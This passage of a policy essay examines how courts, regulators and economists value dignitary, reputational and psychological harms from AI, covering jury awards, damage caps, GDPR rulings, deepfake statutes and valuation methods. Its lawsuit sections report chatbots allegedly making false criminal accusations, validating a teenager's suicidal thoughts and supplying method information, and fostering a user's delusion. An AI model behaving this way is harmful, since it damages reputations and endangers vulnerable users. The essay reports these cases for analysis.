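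Judges have these limits because distress is easier to exaggerate than a broken arm, one careless act can upset thousands of people, and the rules on fault in defamation protect free speech. The limits may be sensible for courts, but a harm that fails to meet one of them may still be large.

### Similar injuries, different sums

Even when claims succeed, awards are uneven. In *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort*, Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein (1989) studied American jury awards for personal injury and found that the severity of the injury explained only about two-fifths of the variation in awards. Some of the remaining variation was legitimate, since two people with the same injury may lose very different wages. But they found large differences in non-economic awards for injuries of similar severity, and proposed giving juries a schedule of values similar to the English guidelines.

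Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar David Schkade looked for the cause in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1998). They gave 899 Texans eligible for jury service short descriptions of injuries caused by companies. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely to punish it, and others set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries of 12. Across the cases, the correlation between two such juries was about 0.9 for punishment ratings but only about 0.4 for dollar awards.

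People agreed on which companies deserved more punishment, but not on how to turn that judgement into money. The rating scale had fixed ends, but the dollar scale had no upper limit or reference point, so one juror might use $100,000 for "severe" and another $10 million.

Discussion among jurors didn't solve the problem. *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), by the same researchers, studied about 3,000 people who deliberated in six-person juries. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

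Another of their experiments, which Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), deals more directly with harms that have no price. In one case a child was burned when his pyjamas caught fire, and in the other a bank lost $10 million through another bank's dishonesty. Among people who saw only one case, the bank received the larger award. Kahneman's explanation is that they had a high number to start from in the bank's case, the $10 million, and none in the child's. Juries normally see one case at a time, but when people in the experiment saw both together, they raised the child's award above the bank's.

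All these experiments concerned punitive damages, and the participants didn't sit through a real trial. In a 2008 case about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon had paid for part of it. But jurors who set damages for humiliation face the same difficulty, since they also have to choose a number on a scale with no upper limit.

### What caps do

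Many American states cap non-economic damages in some types of cases, partly to make awards more predictable. California limited non-economic damages for medical malpractice to $250,000 from 1975 until 2023, when the limit began to rise in steps. The 2026 limit is $470,000 for non-fatal injuries.

Nicholas Pace, Daniela Golinelli and Laura Zakaras (2004) examined 257 California malpractice verdicts in favour of patients from 1995 to 1999 for the research institute RAND. The state's cap on non-economic damages reduced 45% of the awards and cut the total that defendants owed by 30%. It applied more often when the patient had died (58%) than when the patient survived (41%).

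A cap makes the largest awards more alike but leaves differences below it unchanged. It also gives non-economic harms, such as pain, less weight relative to financial losses. Suppose the same medical mistake leaves a surgeon and a retired teacher in constant pain. The surgeon loses $2 million in earnings and can recover all of it, plus up to $470,000 for the pain. The teacher can recover at most $470,000, even if a jury thought her pain was worth $2 million. Lucinda Finley (2004), in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, found that caps reduced women's awards by a larger proportion than men's, because more of women's compensation was non-economic.

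A federal cap on damages already applies to some discrimination by AI, though California's malpractice cap wouldn't apply to a chatbot. If an employer's hiring software deliberately screens out women, each woman it rejects can claim lost pay without a cap. But her damages for emotional pain and her punitive damages together can't exceed $50,000 if the employer has 100 workers or fewer, rising to $300,000 if it has more than 500. Congress set those limits in 1991 and did not link them to inflation. The statute therefore gives a dignitary harm less weight than a financial one, however serious the jury finds it.

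### Small sums for everyone in Europe

European data protection law has almost the opposite rule. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that compensation requires damage as well as a breach of the law, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later rulings accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse of data can count as damage, and that harm from a data breach isn't inherently less significant than a physical injury.

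National courts set the amounts, and they are usually low.

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| Strangers collected Facebook users' data and published it online | Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be enough for loss of control alone |
| The European Commission's website sent a visitor's internet address to Meta in the United States | The EU's General Court awarded €400 in 2025, under a parallel law for EU institutions |
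| A German bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to somebody he knew | A court awarded €1,000, and an appeal court overturned it. The Court of Justice then ruled in 2025 that annoyance and worry can count as damage |
| A Latvian public body published a video that imitated a journalist without his consent | A Latvian appeal court ordered an apology and no money. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for the damage |

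A low award can still matter if many people claim it. Facebook's leak reportedly affected about six million users in Germany, so €100 each would come to €600 million. But few people will go to court over €100 unless somebody organises the claims for them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter about psychological harm. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Injury includes physical harm and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A man could therefore have a claim if a defective companion bot made him clinically depressed, but probably not if it left him lonely and sleepless without a diagnosis. According to the preamble, privacy violations and discrimination shouldn't trigger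 liability under the directive by themselves, so a woman depicted in a fake nude would have to sue under another law unless it made her ill.

### The AI lawsuits so far

None of the best-known American lawsuits over false statements or psychological harm by chatbots has yet produced a court award that an assessor could use as a price.

| Case | Alleged harm | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
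| *Walters v. OpenAI* | False claim of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | False claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol | Starbuck dropped the case after a settlement |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | False accusations of sexual assault, and emotional distress | Going ahead after Google failed to have it dismissed in July 2026 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | False report of a lawsuit, and lost customers | Sent back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026 |
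| *Keene v. Google* | False claim that he was serving a life sentence for murder | Partly survived in September 2026, with a new complaint in October |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending, as one of a large group of coordinated suits |

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights group. The judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, according to the ABA Journal. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had given warnings. Walters admitted that the output hadn't damaged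 him, as Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes. His case is little guide to what courts would award for a damaging falsehood, because the only known reader was a journalist who could check it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, has much better evidence of loss. It says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the summaries, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and less than three months later estimated its damages at $110–210 million. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of damage, but the second range alone is $100 million wide. Wolf River also claims presumed damages,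 which don't require proof of a specific financial loss.

James Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for a type of libel so serious that courts traditionally presume harm. His amended complaint alleges that Google kept repeating false claims about him long after he reported them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). If he proves this, the repetition could be evidence of both fault and further damage.

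Robby Starbuck's 2025 settlement with Meta made him an adviser to the company on political bias in AI, so it gives no usable figure for his reputation. In his case against Google, the judge let his claims for emotional distress proceed too, according to *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (Wulfsohn, 2026). Starbuck says Google's own chatbot generated statements that the company acted deliberately, and he offers these as part of his evidence. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence, Claims Journal reports. Proof of actual malice could allow presumed and punitive damages.

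A court can also protect a reputation without putting a monetary value on the harm. A Munich court found Google responsible for AI Overviews that confused two publishers with companies suspected of fraud. It ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*. Google was contesting the ruling in June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

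The leading cases about mental health all involve deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion bots, after her son Sewell Setzer killed himself. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four similar cases and that the terms were not immediately available.

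Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. A San Francisco judge grouped their case with 12 others in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families can't use strict product liability and will have to prove OpenAI was careless.

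Some of the plaintiffs are alive, including Allan Brooks, whose case appears in the court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order. He says ChatGPT drew him into weeks of delusion about a mathematical discovery. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits against OpenAI over one boy's death and harm to other people's mental health. A verdict in a survivor's case would be more useful to risk assessors than a wrongful-death award, because the jury would have to price the psychological harm separately from a death.

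### A fixed price for a fake nude

Legislators can set damages by statute so that victims don't have to prove a loss. Since 2022, people have been able to sue in US federal court for $150,000 when someone shares their intimate images without consent, and they don't have to show financial harm. It was unclear whether that law covered fakes. The version of the DEFIANCE Act that the Senate passed in January 2026 explicitly covers sexual deepfakes and sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

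In California, a person depicted in a sexual deepfake can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 without proof of loss, and up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Since January 2026, the state's law has also covered some companies that knowingly help others make or distribute such images.

These sums are all far above the breakeven value of $2,000 an image in the earlier safeguard example, except California's minimum, which is below it. At $150,000 an image, preventing that example's 10,000 images would be worth $1.5 billion.

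However, the figures are better evidence that legislators take the harm seriously than of how large it is. They don't seem to come from any study of what victims suffer, and the drafters may have copied them from copyright law. American copyright law also has a maximum of $150,000 for deliberate infringement of one work, and California's original deepfake law used copyright's upper limits of $30,000 and $150,000. A fixed sum also has to be high enough to deter offenders and make a lawsuit worthwhile, so it may exceed the harm in a mild case.

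### How a value of zero removes the duty

The amount a court assigns to a harm can also determine whether a company had to prevent it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody there. Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the loss if it happened (*L*). A person who doesn't take the precaution is negligent if

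*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so *P* should be the reduction in probability. Suppose a company could make its chatbot check court records before describing anyone's criminal history. The check would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 100 false accusations. Without it, five of the victims would lose $40,000 each in wages, and all 100 would suffer some humiliation.

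If humiliation is valued at zero, the check prevents $200,000 of harm, which is less than it costs, so the company isn't negligent for skipping it. Valuing each person's humiliation at $2,000 adds another $200,000 of prevented harm. The total of $400,000 exceeds the cost, so the company should have installed the check, and the same is true for any value above $1,000 per person.

When a harm is purely dignitary and is valued at zero, the expected loss (*P* × *L*) is zero however likely the harm is, so the formula cannot require any precaution that costs anything. For example, it would not require the maker of an image tool to spend any money to stop the tool from producing fake nude images of a million women.

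Real courts are less mechanical. Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and jurors may think a reasonable company doesn't humiliate people to save money. Liability for deliberate wrongs doesn't depend on the formula at all. But a company's lawyers may well use similar arithmetic when they advise on safeguards. If they count only the damages the company is likely to pay, *L* will be close to zero for any harm that courts seldom compensate.

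### Should risk assessors use these figures?

Awards come from an unusual set of cases. American lawyers who represent injured people often work for about a third of the award, so a $3,000 claim for distress would earn the lawyer $1,000, far less than the cost of a trial. Victims with large financial losses or a death in the family find lawyers more easily. Most cases still settle, and George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that reach a verdict tend to be the hardest to predict.

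This selection can make estimates of harm far too high or far too low, depending on how an assessor uses the awards. Suppose a chatbot causes 10,000 people an average of $3,000 worth of distress, or $30 million in all. Only the 20 worst-affected people sue, and they win $100,000 each. Applying the average award to every victim would put the harm at $1 billion, while counting only what the company paid would put it at $2 million. The second mistake is probably more tempting for a company, because $2 million is the amount in its accounts.

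Punitive damages could in theory correct for the victims who never sue. *Punitive Damages*, by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1998), shows that if a company pays for only one in ten of the harms it causes, multiplying each award by ten gives it the right incentive. In the chatbot example, the company pays for $2 million of a $30 million harm, so the multiplier would be 15. But the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, except possibly when a very bad act causes only a small economic loss.

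Settlements are an even less reliable measure of what a harm is worth than court awards. Even if Character.AI's payments became public, they would reflect the risk of losing, the cost of a trial and the value of avoiding publicity, as well as the children's deaths.

The English lists are more suitable because judges wrote them to cover a whole range of injuries, including mild ones. In the earlier example, 10,000 companion-bot users develop severe depression. Even if every case fell at the bottom of the guidelines' "moderate" range, £7,150, the harm would come to £71.5 million. At the bottom of the "severe" range, it would be £669 million. Neither total includes lost earnings or people who became lonelier without becoming ill. The totals are far apart, but using either one gives the harm more weight than leaving the line blank.

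## Should dignity, reputation and peace of mind be given a price?

Risk assessors often compare a cost in dollars with a harm they have described only in words. The strongest evidence for pricing the harm too is that people tend to favour whatever comes with a number, even when they have equivalent information about everything else.

### How numbers change choices

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues ran 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants for *Does counting change what counts?* (2024). In most of them, people chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly decided which attribute appeared as a number, and showed the other in words, symbols or a bar chart.

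In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the five-star hotel, but only 33.0% did when the prices were numbers.

Another experiment shows more clearly that the format distorted people's preferences. Participants chose whether to promote a software engineer who was more likely to advance through the company or one who was more likely to stay. Everyone received a key matching words to percentages, such as "almost certain" for 95%.

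| What appeared as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The results for "neither" and "both" didn't differ significantly, so the distortion came from mixing numbers with words. An assessment that weighs $20 million in costs against "loss of dignity" also mixes the two.

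Chang and colleagues think numbers have this effect because they are easier to compare. They tested this by asking people to choose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefits for the community and one that was more efficient. When the numeric scores were 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan if benefits were given as numbers, and 75.0% chose it if efficiency was. When the same proportions were written as 51/68 and 23/92, which are harder to compare, those shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the numeric attribute lost its advantage.

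In a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, the effect was larger among those who felt more comfortable with numbers, but scores on a short maths test made no significant difference. Professional risk assessors may therefore be more susceptible than most people, though the experiments did not specifically test them.

The experiments tested numbers in general, not money. Grades and percentages were enough to change people's choices, so counting the victims of a harm might keep it from being overlooked as well as pricing it would. Most participants also made a quick choice, in an online survey, about something far less serious than humiliation. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear or reverse in moral decisions, because people may find relying on numbers distasteful.

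No independent team appears to have replicated the findings yet. The nearest evidence comes from *Words or Numbers?* (2025), in which people put prices on lotteries. At two of the five probabilities tested, they set significantly lower prices when they read the chances in words rather than numbers, even after the researchers allowed for people who had misunderstood the words. This supports the view that format matters, but only indirectly, because people were pricing a gamble rather than trading one attribute against another.

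### Asking people what they would pay

Even if a number helps a harm get attention, somebody has to find the right one. Economists can survey people to estimate it. In a contingent valuation survey, people say what they would pay for a benefit. In a choice experiment, they choose between programmes with different costs and results, and economists infer the value from their choices.

In *Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)*, Gann and Cohen (2024) used a choice experiment to price online abuse. They surveyed 2,521 American adults about cyberstalking, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and image-based sexual abuse, which they define to include sexual deepfakes. The typical person would pay $75–85 a year to reduce each crime, which implies about $3,500–6,500 per incident prevented. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people would each pay $80 for a programme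 that prevents 16 incidents among them. Together they would pay $80,000, or $5,000 per incident.

Any price in that range would justify the hypothetical image safeguard discussed earlier, which cost $2,000 per fake nude prevented. But the range is below the average financial cost to victims of the three crimes, $8,874. For image-based abuse alone, the average was $3,113. Subtracting that from the range would leave roughly $400–3,400 for fear and humiliation. A few very large losses raised these averages, and the typical victim lost little or no money.

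The answers may not show how bad people think the abuse is. Some respondents didn't feel at risk themselves, and others thought that victims should be more careful or that offenders should pay. About 55% thought technology companies should pay for the programmes, and someone with that view could refuse to pay $80 even if they considered a fake nude devastating.

The public may also underestimate the harm of online sexual harassment. In *Context and the Perception of Harm*, Tonei and Vecchi (2026) gave people descriptions of the same harassment, set either online or in person. People considered the online version about 7% less serious. The difference came mostly from image-based harassment and was larger among men. If people are wrong to consider online harassment less serious, a price based on a public survey will be too low.

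Asking victims to put a price on harm doesn't solve every problem. *Cyberbullying in New Zealand Societal Cost*, a report by the online safety organisation Netsafe, used victims' willingness to pay to estimate that cyberbullying cost them $75 million in 2018. It valued the time that friends and family spent helping at average earnings, which came to $347 million, over four times as much. It did not estimate long-term effects on health and productivity because it lacked information. A reader could easily conclude from these figures that the harm to victims was smaller than the burden on the people who helped them.

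### Observing what people choose

People don't have to pay the sums they mention in surveys, so economists often prefer to observe real choices. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers gift cards. Some received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and could swap it for a $12 card that didn't. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

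Everyone faced the same choice between privacy and $2, but the number who seemed to value privacy depended on their starting point. An earlier draft of *What Is Privacy Worth?* warns against concluding from people's purchases that they no longer care about privacy.

Observed choices are even harder to find for humiliation, because there is hardly any market in protection from fake nudes. Economists can look at what victims spend afterwards. In Gann and Cohen's survey, 28.6% of victims bought new technology or software to protect themselves. But a woman may spend nothing because she has no money, or because no product can remove a picture from strangers' phones. In either case, her spending is a poor measure of how much the picture hurt her.

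### Pricing a loss of wellbeing

Wellbeing valuation estimates a price for a harm without asking anyone to name one. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. They estimate how much the harm lowers satisfaction and how much extra income raises it, then calculate the change in income that would have the same effect as the harm.

The British Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends a value of £13,000, in 2019 prices, for one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If companion bots made 10,000 users depressed and lowered each user's life satisfaction by one point for a year, the harm would be valued at £130 million. This is within the range of £71.5 million to £669 million that the English court guidelines gave for 10,000 cases of depression.

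In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Posner and Sunstein doubted that direct measures of wellbeing were ready for regulators to use. A standard value makes the arithmetic easy, but researchers still have to show that the bots caused the loss.

The method also fits psychological harm better than dignitary harm. If a woman never learns that colleagues have been sharing a fake nude of her, her life satisfaction may not change, but most people would still think her colleagues had wronged her.

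### Paying to avoid a harm and being paid to accept it

Economists can ask what people would pay to avoid a harm or what compensation they would demand to accept it, and the answers can be very far apart. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 to give access to it. The compensation demanded was 16 times what people would pay, while for other goods it is often about twice as much.

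One reason for such gaps is that people tend to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Another is that their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. A simple model of wellbeing shows how income affects both answers:

*S* = *a* + *b* × ln(*Y*) − *c*

Here *S* is life satisfaction, *Y* is annual income and *c* is the loss of satisfaction from a harm that lasts a year. The constant *a* covers everything else, and *b* measures how much income matters. The logarithm means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. The most a person would pay to avoid the harm, and the least she would accept to put up with it, are

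payment = *Y* × (1 − e^(−*c*/*b*))

compensation = *Y* × (e^(*c*/*b*) − 1).

Suppose a fake nude lowers a woman's satisfaction by half a point, and doubling her income would raise it by half a point. If she earns £30,000, she would pay up to £15,000 to prevent the image, because halving her income would be just as bad. To make up for the image, she would need an extra £30,000. A woman who earns £60,000 and suffers the same loss of satisfaction would pay up to £30,000 to prevent the image, or need an extra £60,000 to make up for it.

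The choice between the questions depends partly on what people are entitled to. If a woman already has a right not to appear in fake nudes, it makes more sense to ask what would compensate her than what she would pay for protection. Yet many people may refuse to answer. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* reports that people often refused to put a price on personal data, and that offering them a share of the profits made no difference. An analyst who leaves out the refusals may exclude the people who care most, but treating each refusal as an infinite price would justify a safeguard at any cost.

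Another problem is that these valuations depend on income. Posner and Sunstein argue that regulators don't help poor people by making them pay for more safety than they want. That argument is good when the people a rule protects also bear its cost, but it is much weaker for an image safeguard, because the company and its users would bear most of the cost while the people in the pictures would get the benefit. Putting a lower value on poor women's humiliation would just give them less protection. Regulators could avoid this by using one value for everyone, as American agencies do for a statistical life.

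### Posner and Sunstein on moral commitments

Posner and Sunstein want agencies to price moral commitments as well. They describe a man called Sam who suffers when fishing nets kill dolphins. Killing the dolphins may be wrong whether or not Sam exists, but it also makes him worse off. They argue that his willingness to pay is the best measure of his loss and that a cost-benefit analysis should include it.

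For fake nudes, agencies using this method would price the distress that other people feel on behalf of the women in the pictures and add it to the women's own losses. The method would not measure the women's dignity, and Posner and Sunstein accept that sparing other people distress isn't the main reason to protect moral values.

Posner and Sunstein's best argument for pricing concerns how strict a rule should be. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo. The resulting rule cost about $5 billion. If a slightly more effective version had cost $50 billion, officials could not have determined from the law whether to choose it. Posner and Sunstein say that critics of pricing have no satisfactory answer to such questions.

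Posner and Sunstein admit that reliable prices for moral benefits may be hard to find. If a survey found that the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish, the total would be over $1 billion. But if people gave the same answer about 1,000 different problems, each would have promised $5,000 a year, about twice the median charitable donation of $2,520, so they may be promising the same money many times. Posner and Sunstein therefore accept that an agency may sometimes be able to say only that a moral benefit is worth more than zero, which doesn't help it decide how strict to be.

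Analysts also have to decide which feelings count. Some people would pay to ban same-sex marriage, and some enjoy other people's suffering. Posner and Sunstein let agencies exclude commitments that conflict with the law, and they exclude the pleasure people take in acute suffering. By similar reasoning, an analyst could ignore what a man would pay to humiliate his former girlfriend with a fake nude. These exclusions are sensible, but they are moral judgements that analysts have to make before they calculate anything.

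### Bayefsky's case against a price

Bayefsky (2014) argues in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* that agencies should weigh dignity without pricing it. One of her objections to pricing is that dignity is hard to separate from other benefits. For example, the Justice Department's figure of 5 cents per use for accessible toilets covered safety and independence as well as freedom from humiliation. Similarly, a woman who would pay $5,000 to prevent a fake nude of herself may be protecting her job and mental health as well as her dignity.

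This doesn't rule out pricing the whole benefit, since the $5,000 figure may be all a regulator needs to judge a safeguard. The problem arises when somebody tries to extract a figure for dignity from that total and use it elsewhere. Bayefsky is particularly worried about this kind of transfer. For example, a price for dignity derived from toilet doors would be of little use in assessing measures against prison rape.

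Bayefsky also thinks that a price misrepresents what people lose. When a shop sells a chair for $100, the payment fully compensates the shop. If a government decides that protecting prisoners from humiliation would cost too much, the humiliation still matters, and Bayefsky thinks officials should acknowledge a loss with no exact equivalent in money, which she calls a moral "remainder".

One objection is that every decision implies a price anyway. A regulator that approved the invented image safeguard would be deciding that preventing each fake nude is worth at least $2,000. Bayefsky replies that weighing dignity against a sum of money is different from pricing it, because weighing leaves room for the remainder. This gives officials a good reason to describe their decision differently, but outsiders can still work out the implied price. That price is only a minimum, and it can mislead if the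 regulator acted for other reasons, such as a legal duty.

Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, objects on more practical grounds that an agency could use dignity to justify almost any pollution rule, because pollution puts people in hospital, where treatment may violate their dignity. He suspects that agencies can price dignity "at least sometimes". Pricing it would restrain officials who invoke dignity whenever a rule's other benefits fall short of its costs, although an official determined to pass a rule could choose a survey that yields a high price.

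### Can people compare dignity with money?

Some philosophers would say there is no correct price to find. Joseph Raz set out a test for incomparable values in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a victim can't decide whether £20,000 or a public apology would be better. If they were equal, an extra £100 should make her choose the money. If she still can't decide, they weren't equal, even though neither was better. A more accurate survey wouldn't find the correct price, because the problem isn't a lack of information.

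In her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to doubt that such values are completely incomparable. Extreme cases are often easy to judge. A sincere apology is clearly better than £1, and preventing a fake nude is clearly worth 10 cents of a company's money. People can therefore compare dignity with money in some cases without an exact exchange rate. A regulator could defend a range of values, even if no single figure within it was correct.

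Bayefsky thinks that a price, however high, gives dignity the wrong kind of value. Part of respecting dignity, in her view, is refusing to think of it in terms of money. Her argument doesn't depend on people being unable to choose. When critics point out that juries already put sums on grave injuries, she replies that damages also serve other purposes, such as deterrence.

The legal scholar Arden Rowell, whose work Bayefsky discusses, notes that people spend money to protect things they consider priceless, such as their children's lives. The amount they spend is a "partial valuation", which reflects some of the value but not necessarily all of it. Rowell worries that agencies that refuse to give a figure will act as if people would pay nothing. But Rowell accepts that dignity may be an exception, because it could arguably lose its value if people exchanged it for money.

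Bayefsky answers that refusing to price dignity is different from refusing to spend money on it. That distinction is logically sound, but readers of an assessment may not make it. Robert Hahn counted unpriced benefits as zero, and the hotel experiment suggests that people can neglect an attribute that has no number without being told to.

Attitudes to monetary compensation also vary between countries. Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues found that people in most of the countries they studied were more favourable than Americans to paying victims of online harassment, and also to apologies and revealing offenders' identities. This makes it less likely that victims everywhere would take an offer of money as an insult, though people can accept compensation without believing that it equals the harm.

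### Describing a sexual deepfake

Instead of a price, Bayefsky proposes "qualitative specificity", which means describing the nature and seriousness of a harm to dignity in its particular setting. The phrase "loss of dignity" would be far too vague. Suppose a pupil uses a chatbot to make a fake nude of his teacher. A specific description might answer these questions:

| Question | Possible answer |
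|---|---|
| What does the image show? | The teacher naked in her own classroom, based on a photograph from the school's website |
| Why did he make it? | To punish her for a low mark, as his classmates understood |
| What control has she lost? | Thirty pupils saw it and some saved copies, so she can't find out who still has it |
| Does it matter that everyone knows it is fake? | It may not change what they believe about her, but they have still treated her body as theirs to display |
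| What happened next? | She dreads going to work, and a parent asked what she had done to provoke it |
| Whom would a safeguard affect? | It would also stop some adults from making nude images of themselves |

For a rule that covers many such images, officials could add research on how common the abuse is and how it affects victims. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 22.6% of over 16,000 adults surveyed in ten countries had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. Among the victims in Gann and Cohen's survey, 55.7% felt anxious, sad, unsafe or trapped, 22.8% said others blamed them, and 13.6% had suicidal thoughts. Gann and Cohen's figures also include victims of cyberstalking and doxing, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of deepfakes.

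A description like this gives victims something specific to correct. The teacher could tell officials that the parent's question hurt more than the picture did, but she would have little to say about a figure of $5,000. The description also helps officials notice when a safeguard would harm someone else's dignity. *Virtue Analysis* points out that Sunstein shows how dignity can add to a rule's benefits but not how to treat it as a cost.

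The main weakness of describing a harm rather than pricing it is that two officials could read the same description and make opposite decisions. Bayefsky responds that a description offers only as much certainty as there really is. This is reasonable for a single difficult case, but less reassuring for an agency that makes hundreds of decisions and ought to treat similar victims alike.

### Where the two sides would decide differently

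The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Bayefsky's argument is about dignity, so it doesn't rule out pricing the wages a job applicant loses because of a false accusation, or the cost of treating a companion-bot user's depression. She also accepts that protecting dignity can cost too much. Both sides could easily approve a safeguard that prevents 10,000 fake nudes for $20 million.

They are more likely to disagree about a stricter version. Suppose it costs $80 million and prevents 12,000 images. The extra $60 million prevents 2,000 more images, at $30,000 each. An analyst who valued each image at $6,500, the top of Gann and Cohen's range, would value the 2,000 images at $13 million and reject the stricter version. An analyst who used the $150,000 in damages that American law allows for sharing a real intimate image would value them at $300 million and accept it. The decision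 depends on the price, so somebody has to justify the choice of price before it can settle the matter.

An official who followed Bayefsky would ask what the extra 2,000 images show. The official might consider $30,000 each reasonable if the images depict violent assaults, but not if they are mild and nobody has shared them. A single average price would hide that difference, although an analyst could price different kinds of image separately.

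An official price makes it easier to check whether an agency is consistent, but critics can also check without one, as long as the agency publishes each safeguard's cost and the number of images it would prevent. If the agency rejects this safeguard at $30,000 per image prevented and accepts a similar one at $60,000, critics can demand an explanation.

Bayefsky's method would still put $60 million beside a written description, the kind of mixture that distorted people's choices in the promotion experiment. Officials could add the 2,000 images and the $30,000 cost per image to the description, so that the harm has a number too. Nobody has tested whether that would stop the $60 million from dominating the decision.

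## Can these harms be measured or ranked without money?

An official who wants to add a number to a written description can count victims instead of pricing the harm. Fake nudes are fairly easy to count because each image is a separate item that someone can find. Psychological harm is harder to count from outside. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) points out that the effects of AI companions on people's relationships rarely appear as individual incidents. The AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, also depends on journalists, so it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. A single entry may cover one victim or many.

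AI companies can search their own chat logs, and two of them have published what they found.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of serious distress in a given week. The technology newsletter Platformer converted these rates into numbers of people, using the 800 million who then used ChatGPT every week. The rate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or 560,000 people.

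| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. Gomez and colleagues' figure of about 500,000 people at risk is therefore too low for what they describe. They apply the 0.07% rate to suicidal thoughts as well, although OpenAI counts those separately. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates hadn't changed, about 1.35 million of those users would have been heavily attached to ChatGPT.

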